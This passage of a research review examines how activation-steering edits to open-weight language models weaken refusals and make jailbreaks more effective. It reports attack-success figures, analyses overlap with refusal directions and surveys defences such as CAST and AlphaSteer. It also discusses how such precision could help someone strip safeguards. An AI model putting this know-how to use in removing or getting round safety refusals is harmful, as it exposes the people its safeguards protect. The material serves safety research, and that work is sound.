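These increases are far too large to be chance, unlike most of the gains in refusal suppression described earlier. The smallest was 46 more answers to the 400 harmful requests. The trade-off was worst on Llama-3, where compliance steering eliminated two refusals per 100 harmless requests but made the model answer 146 more of the 400 harmful ones.

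Although its purpose is benign, a vector that suppresses refusal of harmless requests acts on the same behaviour that protects against harmful ones, so the compliance result is less surprising than it looks. Steering a model towards JSON output has no obvious connection to refusal, so it is the better test of accidental damage to safeguards.

The size of the JSON effect depends on the measurement, though. Xiong and colleagues also counted refusals on a second set of harmful requests, using two automated judges. JSON steering lowered the refusal rate by 2 to 15 points according to one judge and by 3 to 5 according to the other. The judges' refusal rates for the unedited Llama-3 were 25% and 86%, so at least one of them is unreliable on that model. The attack success rates in the table come from a different classifier, which detects harmful content instead of refusals, and they are probably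 more trustworthy.

Steering also helped an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's answers. This jailbreak succeeded on 71% to 77% of requests to the unedited models. Compliance steering raised its success rate to 81% to 94%, and JSON steering to 80% to 90%. (The paper's text mentions rates of up to 99%, but the highest figure in its tables is 94.25%.) Two other jailbreaks also succeeded more often on steered versions of Llama-2, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests, and the increases with JSON steering were two or three answers.

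### The first few words of a reply

Xiong and colleagues think that steering does its damage by changing how a reply begins. They build on an earlier hypothesis that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, where a model starts either to refuse or to answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a reply splits into two factors:

P(reply | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

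Invented numbers for formality show how much can depend on the first factor. Suppose a model opens 95% of its emails formally. An email with a formal opening stays formal 99% of the time, and one with a casual opening turns formal 10% of the time. The share of formal emails is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.95

Now suppose an edit cuts formal openings to 60% and changes nothing else:

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.10 ≈ 0.63

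The share of formal emails falls by about 31 percentage points even though the edit affected only the opening words. Similarly, an edit that makes a reply start with a JSON bracket or a cheerful phrase could bypass a refusal without removing anything the model learned about harm.

Xiong and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. First, they compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions for each token of a fixed set of replies. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens, especially in replies to harmful requests. Part of this early difference might appear after any edit, because a model has the most options at the start of a reply and later tokens follow largely from the text already there. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is more informative, because that explanation applies to both.

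Second, Xiong and colleagues looked at Llama-3's activations and found that steering moved those for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, 61% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58% under JSON steering. Yet compliance steering produced nearly twice as many harmful answers as JSON steering, so the map doesn't track behaviour closely. Such maps distort distances, and they treat the boundary between the two sides only as an illustration. The early-token account is plausible and fits both measurements. Restoring the model's usual opening words during steering, to see whether the refusals come back, would test it more directly.

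### Why ordinary checks miss the damage

A developer could run the usual checks on a steered model and find nothing wrong. Goyal and Daumé distinguish ordinary refusals from refusals under jailbreaks. They used five methods to reduce over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then tested robustness by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks.

The problem was clearest in Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unedited model had a safety score of 0.97 on plainly worded harmful requests and 0.55 on jailbroken ones. After the edits, the score on plainly worded requests changed by between −0.10 and +0.01, and only one method caused a statistically significant drop. General knowledge, school mathematics and fluency didn't change significantly. But the score on jailbroken requests fell by 0.19 to 0.30, to between 0.25 and 0.36. Goyal and Daumé describe this as a 35%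 to 55% drop, relative to the starting score. On the other three models, the score on jailbroken requests fell by 0.05 to 0.18.

They attribute the gap to jailbreaks disguising harmful requests, which brings the requests' activations close to those of harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests then makes it more willing to answer the disguised ones too.

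An example using formality shows why tests with plainly worded harmful requests don't detect this. Suppose a model treats a letter as formal if its activation has a component of at least 2 along the formality direction. A conventional business letter has a component of 8, and a business letter full of slang has a component of 3. An edit that subtracts 2 from both leaves them at 6 and 1, so the model still treats the conventional letter as formal but not the slangy one. Somebody who tests only conventional letters will conclude that the edit had no effect. Plainly worded harmful requests are like the conventional letter, because they start far enough above the threshold for refusal that the model still refuses them after the edit.

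Goyal and Daumé's plots of the activations support this account, although they show only two of thousands of dimensions. The same pattern appeared when they edited models to follow a supplied document, so this fragility is evidently not limited to safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy without any document changed by at most 0.06, but accuracy with a distracting passage fell by 0.21 to 0.25 from a starting value of 0.46.

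In general, the more a method reduced over-refusal, the more robustness the model lost. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five methods' rankings by gain on the main over-refusal test and by loss of robustness have a Spearman correlation of 0.9. But on a harder set of innocent questions, one method raised the share that the model answered from 43% to 100%, by far the largest gain, while its loss of robustness was only average for the group. This method separates false refusals from genuine ones before editing, which suggests that greater precision can add some usefulness without a matching loss of safety.

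### Building in a safety constraint

Goyal and Daumé tried adding harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the examples used to build the vector for four of their methods, but this helped little. On Llama-3.1-8B, the four methods reduced jailbreak robustness by 0.27 to 0.32 without the added examples and by 0.19 to 0.30 with them.

Most of that improvement came from one method, whose loss shrank from 0.32 to 0.19. But the constraint also stopped this method from working as intended. Without the constraint, the edited model answered 32 percentage points more of the harder innocent questions than the original did, but with it the edited model answered 21 points fewer than the original.

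The results were probably weak because the harmful examples were all plainly worded. They hold the model's behaviour steady on requests it was already refusing by a wide margin, but do little for disguised requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance. Adding jailbreaks to the examples might work better, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new jailbreaks.

Xiong and colleagues had more success with a similar remedy, STEER-BIND. It derives the vector from equal numbers of harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. They tried it on one model, Llama-3-8B:

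| | Unedited | Compliance steering | STEER-BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Attack success, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Attack success, with jailbreak | 73% | 93% | 76% |

On these figures, STEER-BIND removed nearly all the added vulnerability, even under the jailbreak. But the benefit could be closer to 5 points than 17, because in the main experiment the jailbreak succeeded on 81% of requests to the same model under compliance steering, not 93%. The test also can't show whether STEER-BIND preserves a worthwhile gain in helpfulness, because Llama-3 refused so few harmless requests to begin with. A model like Gemma-7B, which refused 18% of harmless requests, would have been a better test.

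### Newer models and other traits

The biggest limitation of *Steering Externalities* is that its three main models date from 2023 and 2024. But Xiong and colleagues repeated the compliance experiment, with 50 harmful requests, on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6% (three answers) without a jailbreak and from 62% to 84% with one. The second increase is about 2.6 standard errors by the formula used earlier, so it is probably real. In a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, the rates rose similarly, from 0% to 2% and from 52% to 70%. Both models resisted plain requests much better than the older ones, but steering still seems to have made them easier to jailbreak. Whether JSON steering would affect them is unknown, because the software Xiong and colleagues used for it didn't support either model.

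Stronger evidence comes from edits for corrigibility. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered two Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.1-8B to be more corrigible and tested them on 1,073 harmful requests. With an ordinary steering vector, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 46% on the 4B Gemma, from 11% to 33% on the 12B Gemma, and from 17% to 26% on Llama. The models' preference for corrigible answers rose by only 3 to 8 points. This result is awkward for safety researchers, who usually want corrigibility. Perhaps a model that becomes more willing to accept correction also becomes more agreeable in general.

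Even when Yu and colleagues fitted the vector better by optimising it directly for corrigibility, the attack success rate was still 42% and 35% on the two Gemma models. Optimising for the target does not account for side effects, so a more sophisticated method is not necessarily more precise.

In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering towards corrigibility raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0% on 320 requests. Subtracting the refusal direction from the steering vector didn't fully restore safety. It worked better to search for a new vector that has the same effect as the original on ordinary prompts but leaves the model's response to harmful ones unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this brought attack success down to roughly the unedited level or below while keeping the gain in corrigibility.

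The repair worked less well on newer models. When Yu and colleagues tried it on the two Gemma 3 models, attack success remained at 39% and 26%. Their own method, which first replaces part of the model with a component trained to preserve refusals under steering, brought the rates down to about 14% and 12%, close to the 11% measured without edits. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) pursues a similar aim. These repairs are the best evidence that accidental damage comes from imprecise edits, because they reduce the harm to refusals while the edits keep most or all of their intended effect. However, somebody has to know about the side effect and supply examples of it beforehand.

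Larger models aren't necessarily safer from this problem. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering changes jailbreak success more in larger models, although in Yu and colleagues' experiment the smaller Gemma was affected more.

### Vectors from harmful and harmless training

Edits don't always weaken refusals, and a study of emergent misalignment contains a contrasting example. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, to misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could produce the same result without retraining. They built vectors from the changes that training on insecure code had made to a model's activations, and applied them to the original model. They measured the share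 of replies that were both harmful and coherent on two benchmarks with 613 harmful requests in total.

The six models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three came from the recent Qwen3.5 family. The unedited models gave harmful answers to at most 4.3% of requests on either benchmark, and the steered models to between 11% and 62%. In every model, steering raised these rates more than the insecure-code training from which the vector came. On Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, the rates on the two benchmarks were 23% and 35% with steering, compared with 20% and 29% after training.

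These vectors capture the effects of harmful training, so the results are weak evidence about benign edits. In the control experiment, which is more relevant, Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3.5-27B with secure code, and the resulting vector produced no harmful answers on either benchmark. All but one of the 613 replies were coherent, so garbled output can't explain this result.

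This is a clear case of steering that left safeguards intact in a recent model. But Cao and colleagues scored only harmfulness and coherence, so the vector may have left refusals alone because it had little effect of any kind. Training on secure code, though harmless in itself, did weaken the model's refusals, and it gave harmful answers to 10% and 15% of requests. The vector taken from that training didn't reproduce the damage.

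### Edits that strengthen refusals

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found cases where an edit seemed to improve safety. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training, so that the weights shift less toward that trait. Developers then remove the vector before using the model. Tang and colleagues trained three models on data that encourages hallucination, with and without preventative steering. Without it, the attack success rate was 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and 91% on Qwen2.5-14B. With the strongest steering they tried, the rates were 22%, 4% and 6%.

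The high starting rates explain much of this improvement. Training on the hallucination data had apparently already weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may mostly have prevented that damage. It prevented a larger share of the damage to refusals than of the hallucination it was designed to prevent, since at least 70% of the hallucination trait remained in each model.

For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate stayed at 48% on one test and fell from 67% to 61% on a second, while unsafe answers rose from 42% to 59% on a third. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have reported no effect, a benefit or a harm. General knowledge scores changed by about two points at most, so they did not reveal the changes in safety. Each figure comes from a single training run, and some of the smaller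 differences may be noise.

In a broader survey, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the results on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a detectable side effect. The typical detectable effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Side effects therefore seem to depend on what the vector represents, not just on the model being disturbed.

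Nearly two-thirds of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse. Safety-related behaviours fitted this pattern less well on the Gemma models. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. A language model scored the answers to ordinary and borderline requests, so the scores don't measure attack success. A vector with no visible effect here could still make a model easier to jailbreak.

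### What accidental damage means for deliberate removal

Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model gains little from accidental damage, because they can target refusal directly. In the comparisons described earlier, a single vector aimed at refusal reached attack success rates of 76% to 94%, while the JSON vectors never exceeded 20% without a jailbreak. Accidental damage mainly harms people who customise a model in good faith and then offer it to others. Their users can exploit the weakness with text prompts alone, and sharing weights that contain the edit spreads the weakness further.

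Accidental damage can make deliberate removal easier. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports training Qwen 2.5 32B to detect when it was being steered, which could be a useful defence. This training alone raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 1% to 23%. Steering towards harmful compliance then raised the original model's rate to at most 13%, an increase of 12 points, and the retrained model's rate to 49%, an increase of 26 points. The experiment covered only one model and 100 requests, and the initial damage came from retraining rather than steering, but it suggests that an attacker can benefit from safeguards that somebody else has already weakened.

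Methods like those of Yu and colleagues and Aravindan and colleagues reduce accidental weakening of safeguards by separating refusal from the trait that a developer wants to change. The same separation could also help someone remove refusal while leaving everything else alone. Both groups' experiments show only that it can protect refusals, so how much it would help an attacker is still unknown.

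## Why does an edit aimed at one trait reach refusal?

An edit aimed at one trait affects refusal partly because its steering vector also has a component along the refusal direction. The size of this component predicts fairly well which edits weaken refusals and which strengthen them. But removing it typically eliminates only 15% to 25% of the effect, so most of the effect must have other causes. Researchers have several plausible explanations for the rest, and which of them is right affects which improvements in steering should also make safeguards easier to remove.

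### How overlap moves a score

The simplest account treats refusal as a threshold on a score. It fits the finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on one direction. Let *w* be a direction of length 1 and *h* an activation. The score is the component w · h, and the model shows the behaviour when the score is high enough. Adding a steering vector *v* with strength α gives

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

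The score therefore shifts by α(w · v) for every input. If the overlap w · v is negative, the edit lowers the score, and if the overlap is zero, the score doesn't change.

Take the formality direction from earlier, (0.8, 0.6), and suppose a model replies formally when its score is at least 3.5. The activation (5, 0) has a score of 4, so the reply is formal. Now someone adds a vector for shorter replies, (−2, 1), with a strength of 1. Its overlap with formality is

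0.8 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −1

The score falls to 3 and the reply turns casual, although nobody meant to change its tone. This is compatible with the early-token explanation from Xiong and colleagues, because a small shift could matter most when the model generates its first words.

Projection removes the overlap. Subtracting the vector's component along the formality direction gives

(−2, 1) − (−1) × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.2, 1.6)

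The new overlap is 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.6 × 1.6 = 0. If the simple account were complete, the corrected vector would shorten replies without changing their tone, however strongly it was applied.

### An audit of six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this account in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination, survival instinct and self-awareness, and applied them to six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests, once in plain wording and once with each of two simple jailbreaks.

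Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. The changes were mostly under 15 points on plain requests, but the increases often exceeded 30 points with a jailbreak. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, as the formula predicts.

A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering towards it affected refusal. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models answer more harmful requests, which seems natural, but steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them answer fewer. Overlap with the refusal direction was a better predictor. Vectors that raised attack success pointed against that direction, and vectors that lowered it pointed along it. On the Qwen models, overlap also predicted false refusals, which self-awareness steering made less common and anti-LGBTQ steering made much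 more common.

For each vector, the researchers calculated how quickly attack success changed with steering strength. They then measured how much of the variation between vectors a straight line based on overlap could explain. The table shows this share, and the last column shows how much of the disturbance disappeared when they removed the overlap:

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B | Disturbance removed |
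|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66% | 2% | 88% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 87% | 94% | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% | 87% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 85% | 88% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 91% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 88% | 91% | 19% |

The paper's main result is in the column for jailbreak A, where overlap explains at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. This exception probably matters less than it seems, because steering changed that model's attack success rate under jailbreak A by only 1.4 points on average, which left little variation to explain. Overlap was also a good predictor for Qwen2.5-3B in the other two settings.

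However, each percentage comes from only nine vectors. The usual 95% confidence interval for a value of 87% runs from about 50% to 97%, so the relationship is real but its strength is uncertain.

Under both jailbreaks, the same cosine similarity with the refusal direction went with a larger change in attack success in larger Qwen models. Plain requests showed no clear trend with size. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the steering vector, which also affects the shift in the score, so the trend may instead be due to longer vectors in larger models.

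### Why removing the overlap does so little

To check whether overlap causes the damage or only correlates with it, Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted each steering vector's component along the refusal direction and repeated the tests. The average change in attack success shrank in all 18 combinations of model and setting, so the overlap seems to cause some of the disturbance. Some of the reduction may simply reflect a smaller edit, because removing a component also shortens the vector. The brevity vector above, for example, became 11% shorter.

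Even taken at face value, the reduction was typically 15% to 25%, whereas the simple account predicts 100%. It may seem odd that overlap can explain 85% of the variation between vectors and so little of the effect of each one. Suppose formality depends on the sum of a vocabulary score and a greeting score, but researchers have found only the vocabulary direction. Steering vectors for three other traits shift the two scores as follows:

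| Trait | Vocabulary | Greeting | Total shift | Total after removing vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | −1 | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| Politeness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Caution | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

Overlap with the vocabulary direction predicts the total shift perfectly, but removing that overlap reduces the shift by only 20%. It predicts the shift so well because it correlates with a larger, unmeasured overlap. Overlap with the refusal direction in the audit could likewise predict an effect while causing only a small part of it.

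Two of the same researchers found a similar gap in a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). They steered three models towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested them on plain requests and six jailbreaks. Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors undid 13% of the average increase in attack success on Qwen2.5-7B, 15% on Llama-3.1-8B and 45% on Qwen2.5-14B.

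### Several directions for refusal

One explanation for the remainder is that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector that no longer overlaps with one of them still overlaps with others. There is good evidence that such directions exist. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal in all the models they studied, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions lying between these also control refusal. The researchers found other directions that barely affect one another anywhere in the network. On Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these weakened refusal more than removing one did, which suggests that they belong to separate mechanisms.

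A later study, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), seems to disagree. It tested how many directions it takes to control a behaviour reliably, meaning the number beyond which adding more brings little improvement. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers derived that direction in different ways, and several of the resulting directions worked about equally well, so more than one direction can control refusal on its own.

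Both results make sense if refusal needs several conditions to hold at once. Suppose a model writes a formal email only when its vocabulary score and its greeting score are both high. Lowering either score makes the email casual, so one direction is enough to control formality. But an edit that leaves the vocabulary score alone can still make the email casual by lowering the greeting score. Whether refusal works this way is unknown.

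Refusal in other contexts is more complicated. When Wang and colleagues told the models to turn down every request, including harmless ones, even five directions didn't give reliable control. Removing them had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. Other work points the same way:

- In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for 11 kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. After the researchers removed the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear, incomplete or beyond their abilities.
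- *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that false refusals spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests, so an edit along only a few directions may miss much of what causes them.

Li and Kasneci offer more direct evidence about the remainder. For each steering vector, they searched for a single direction they could remove from it to restore refusals while preserving the intended effect. Removing that direction brought average attack success below the unedited level on both Qwen models and to within one point of it on Llama, while 88% to 113% of the intended effect remained. The directions they found for different traits resembled one another only partly, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. When they averaged the directions for three traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 points to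 4.7. Removing a direction fitted to sycophancy itself eliminated the whole increase.

They conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. This seems right in practice, but it doesn't show that they isolated the part that did the damage. Removing a freely chosen direction can also add a push the other way. Suppose a vector for brevity is (4, −1), where the first number is how much it shortens replies and the second is how much more formal it makes them. Removing its component along (0.28, −0.96) gives approximately (3.4, 1.0), which still shortens replies but makes them more formal instead of less. We would expect this kind of overcorrection to lower attack success below the unedited level. So refusal may still depend on several directions, even though removing two, four or eight gave no better overall trade-off than removing one.

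### Changes in later layers

The remainder may also come from the layers after the edit. Even if a vector has no overlap with the refusal direction at the layer where it is added, later layers can turn it into a change along that direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest this as one of two explanations for their results. The other is that the model has multiple refusal directions.

Suppose the first number in an activation is formality and the second is brevity, and the model writes formally when formality is at least 3.5. An edit changes (4, 0) to (4, 4), so it has no overlap with formality. But if a later layer subtracts a quarter of the *size* of the second number from the first, formality becomes

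4 − 0.25 × |4| = 3

and the reply turns casual. Reversing the edit gives (4, −4), and formality still falls to 3. No fixed score can behave like this, because α(w · v) changes sign when α does.

Llama-3.1-8B showed this pattern in Li and Kasneci's experiments. Under one jailbreak, steering strongly towards the three traits raised attack success by 30 points on average, and steering strongly away from them raised it by 24. The regressions in the earlier audit couldn't have detected it because they used the difference between attack success at the two extremes of steering, which is near zero when attack success rises by similar amounts at both.

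Wollschläger and colleagues observed the interaction between layers more directly. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions from the activations, the other became weaker in later layers, whichever one they removed. Perpendicular directions can therefore affect each other, although this experiment did not test a refusal direction with a direction for an unrelated trait.

The effect of random vectors is even harder to explain by overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, reported that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. The paper's revised abstract gives a lower range of 1% to 13%. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any fixed direction, so a random vector would have to be very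 long to shift a refusal score much. General disruption of the later layers seems a more likely cause. In the survey by Ong and colleagues, however, random directions changed almost nothing.

A vector could also act on something that refusal depends on. In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports separate directions for complying with a request and for perceiving it as harmful. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet steering along either could make a model refuse. An edit that made requests seem less harmful might therefore weaken refusals even if it barely overlapped with the compliance direction.

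### Traits that share dimensions

These explanations leave open why a vector for self-awareness or brevity should overlap with refusal in the first place. One hypothesis is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. Three traits can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. Spread as far apart as possible, their directions are

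formality (1, 0), warmth (−0.5, 0.87), brevity (−0.5, −0.87)

The formality, warmth and brevity vectors each have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with the other two, so steering towards formality also reduces warmth and brevity. Removing the warmth component from the formality vector gives (0.75, 0.43), which no longer affects warmth but reduces brevity more, because its overlap with brevity changes from −0.5 to −0.75. The effect would be weaker in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions and so far more room for vectors that barely overlap.

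Li and Kasneci cite superposition as a reason harmless vectors interfere with refusal. They don't test this, but their results allow a rough check. If traits were tightly packed, correcting a vector's effect on refusal should have disturbed other abilities. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and trivia mostly rose or fell by no more than a few points. This is weak evidence against tight packing, since four broad tests could easily miss damage to particular traits.

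Directions can also overlap without superposition. The audit computed the refusal direction as the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights may point the same way because both contrasts involve hostile text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) gives an example with images. In Gemma 3, activations for images lie far along the refusal direction whether the images are safe or unsafe. Subtracting a component common to images made the refusal direction more useful, so the overlap was largely an offset shared by images.

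Multiple refusal directions and interactions between layers both have direct experimental support and could contribute to the remaining effect on refusal. Superposition is still a hypothesis about why the overlap exists. Researchers could test these explanations by removing the refusal component from a vector, following the vector through the network, and checking whether the component reappears. If it does, later layers are rebuilding it. If refusals weaken without it, other directions must be involved.

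### Reasoning models

A model that reasons in writing has another place to store a decision to refuse. In May 2026, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, examined this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They varied what happened to the written reasoning while they steered the model away from refusal:

| Condition | Harmful requests answered |
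|---|---|
| Steering, original reasoning kept | 39–43% |
| Steering, no reasoning | 70% |
| Steering, new reasoning written under steering | 94% |
| No steering, reasoning from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently helped preserve refusals, since steering worked much better without it. The altered reasoning alone also undid refusals in nearly half of cases. A single score computed from one activation can't describe this process, because the edit changes the text, which then changes later activations.

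Yang and colleagues found that steering overcame 94% of refusals when the model wrote new reasoning, as it normally would. They suggest that reasoning makes such models more resistant to changes in activations alone. That is true when the reasoning stays fixed, but the practical protection looks small. The study covers one 8-billion-parameter model, and its rates varied with the steering settings.

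Results from ordinary chat models may not carry over to larger reasoning models. As a check on its method, *PRISM* (2026) tested how much the refusal direction could change compliance with harmful requests. Compliance rose by 30.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B but only 3.4 in Qwen3-32B. Refusal may work differently in Qwen3-32B, or this way of finding the direction may just not suit that model well.

### Which gains in precision should carry over

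If this account is roughly right, transfer should depend on why a new method is more precise. Reducing noise should help with almost any target. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that larger sets of examples make vectors less noisy, which allows stronger steering before the text becomes incoherent. That process isn't specific to tone or formatting. The cleaned vectors of Azizi and colleagues should transfer for the same reason. But the gain for refusal may be modest, because an ordinary vector already controls it well.

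Methods that reduce the side effects of editing one trait should also carry over to safeguard removal, mainly by making it less damaging to the rest of the model. Overlap is symmetric (w · v = v · w), so if a tone vector disturbs refusal because the two overlap, a refusal vector will also disturb tone, and the same kind of correction could help in both cases. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in seven models, refusal directions fitted to limit side effects reduced the loss on a truthfulness test by 40% on average, compared with the standard direction. Attack success was similar when they removed either direction from the activations. They didn't test the same method on a harmless trait, so this isn't a direct measurement of transfer.

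Gains from using several directions, or from varying the edit with the input, should carry over less to removing refusal. They help when a trait takes different forms in different contexts, as hallucination and false refusals probably do. Safety refusal already responds to one direction, so extra flexibility can add less. In the retest, the cluster method had only a small advantage over a single vector, which fits this prediction. The later method of Abdullaev and colleagues produced a larger gain on Gemma, which fits less well but could be due to chance.

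Improvements that rely on knowledge of one trait should hardly carry over to refusal. Better examples of formal writing improve a formality vector but provide no information about refusal. Jailbreak tests by Goyal and Daumé suggest that some apparent gains in precision may not even reduce overlap with refusal.

The distinction between simple and complex targets would be wrong if methods that use several directions improved refusal suppression as much as they improve control of hallucination. A fair test would apply each kind of improvement separately to both kinds of target, with settings chosen in advance and enough requests to detect a difference of a few points.

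## Can the same precision protect safeguards?

More precise steering can make a model refuse more harmful requests while degrading ordinary use much less than older methods did. This works well when a company runs the model on its own servers and the public can only send text. It does little against someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person chooses which edits to run. The methods themselves can help defenders as much as attackers, but attackers generally benefit more when the weights are open.

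### Early protection and its cost

It is easy to make a model refuse more, but hard to make it refuse only what it should. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to do this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a feature that was active when the model refused a request, and held it at a high value in every conversation.

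At the stronger of the two main settings, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 58% to 96%, and the success rate of a jailbreak spread over several messages fell from 56% to 33%. But the model also refused 68% of safe prompts, up from 6%. Its score fell from 69% to 36% on general knowledge and from 83% to 36% on school mathematics. The model never refused a question on these tests, so the edit must have damaged its abilities directly.

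Instructing the model to consider safety before answering cut the success rate of the same jailbreak to 29% and left the test scores almost unchanged. The instruction was less effective on single unsafe prompts, of which the model refused 70%. It also tripled refusals of safe prompts to 18%. Still, an edit that halves a model's test scores is hard to justify when a one-sentence instruction achieves a good part of the benefit.

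### Steering only when a condition is met

One way to limit the damage is to leave most inputs alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that uses two vectors. A condition vector *c* represents a class of inputs, and a behaviour vector *v* represents the change to make. In its simplest form, the edit is

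h′ = h + gαv, where g = 1 if |cos(h, c)| > θ, and g = 0 otherwise

Here cos(h, c) is the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector, and θ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

Suppose someone wants to make emails more formal and leave other texts alone. Let *c* be (1, 0), *v* be (0, 2), α be 1 and θ be 0.7. An email with the activation (4, 3) has a similarity to *c* of 4/5 = 0.8, which is above θ, so the edit adds α*v* and changes the activation to (4, 5). A poem at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 and stays as it is. But a shopping list at (8, 6) also has a similarity of 0.8, so it becomes more formal too. The edit is applied either in full or not at all, so its precision depends on how well the condition separates emails from other texts.

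In Lee and colleagues' tests, the method raised Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusals of harmful prompts from 46% to 91%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 0% to only 2%. An unedited Llama 3.1 8B, which had more safety training than some of the edited models, refused 76% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Developers can also combine conditions, or reverse one so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversed conditions worked better for distinctive topics, such as hate speech, than for legal advice, which resembles other topics more closely.

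Later tests showed that the condition can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, reported that three models with CAST scored zero on two mathematics tests. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, found a similar drop in Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics, from 75% to 0.4%. When they examined the condition, they found that it triggered steering on many mathematics questions.

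Both groups were comparing CAST with their own methods, and its performance depends on several settings, so a better-tuned version might have avoided this. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that CAST lowered four models' scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports the opposite problem, in which the condition often prevented steering altogether, so toxicity fell only a little. The method's weak point seems to be its hard threshold, although the amount of damage this causes varies.

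### An edit that nearly vanishes on ordinary text

AlphaSteer replaces the threshold with a matrix Δ that computes a different edit for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the strength. Let the columns of a matrix H_b be the activations of many harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues require that

ΔH_b = 0

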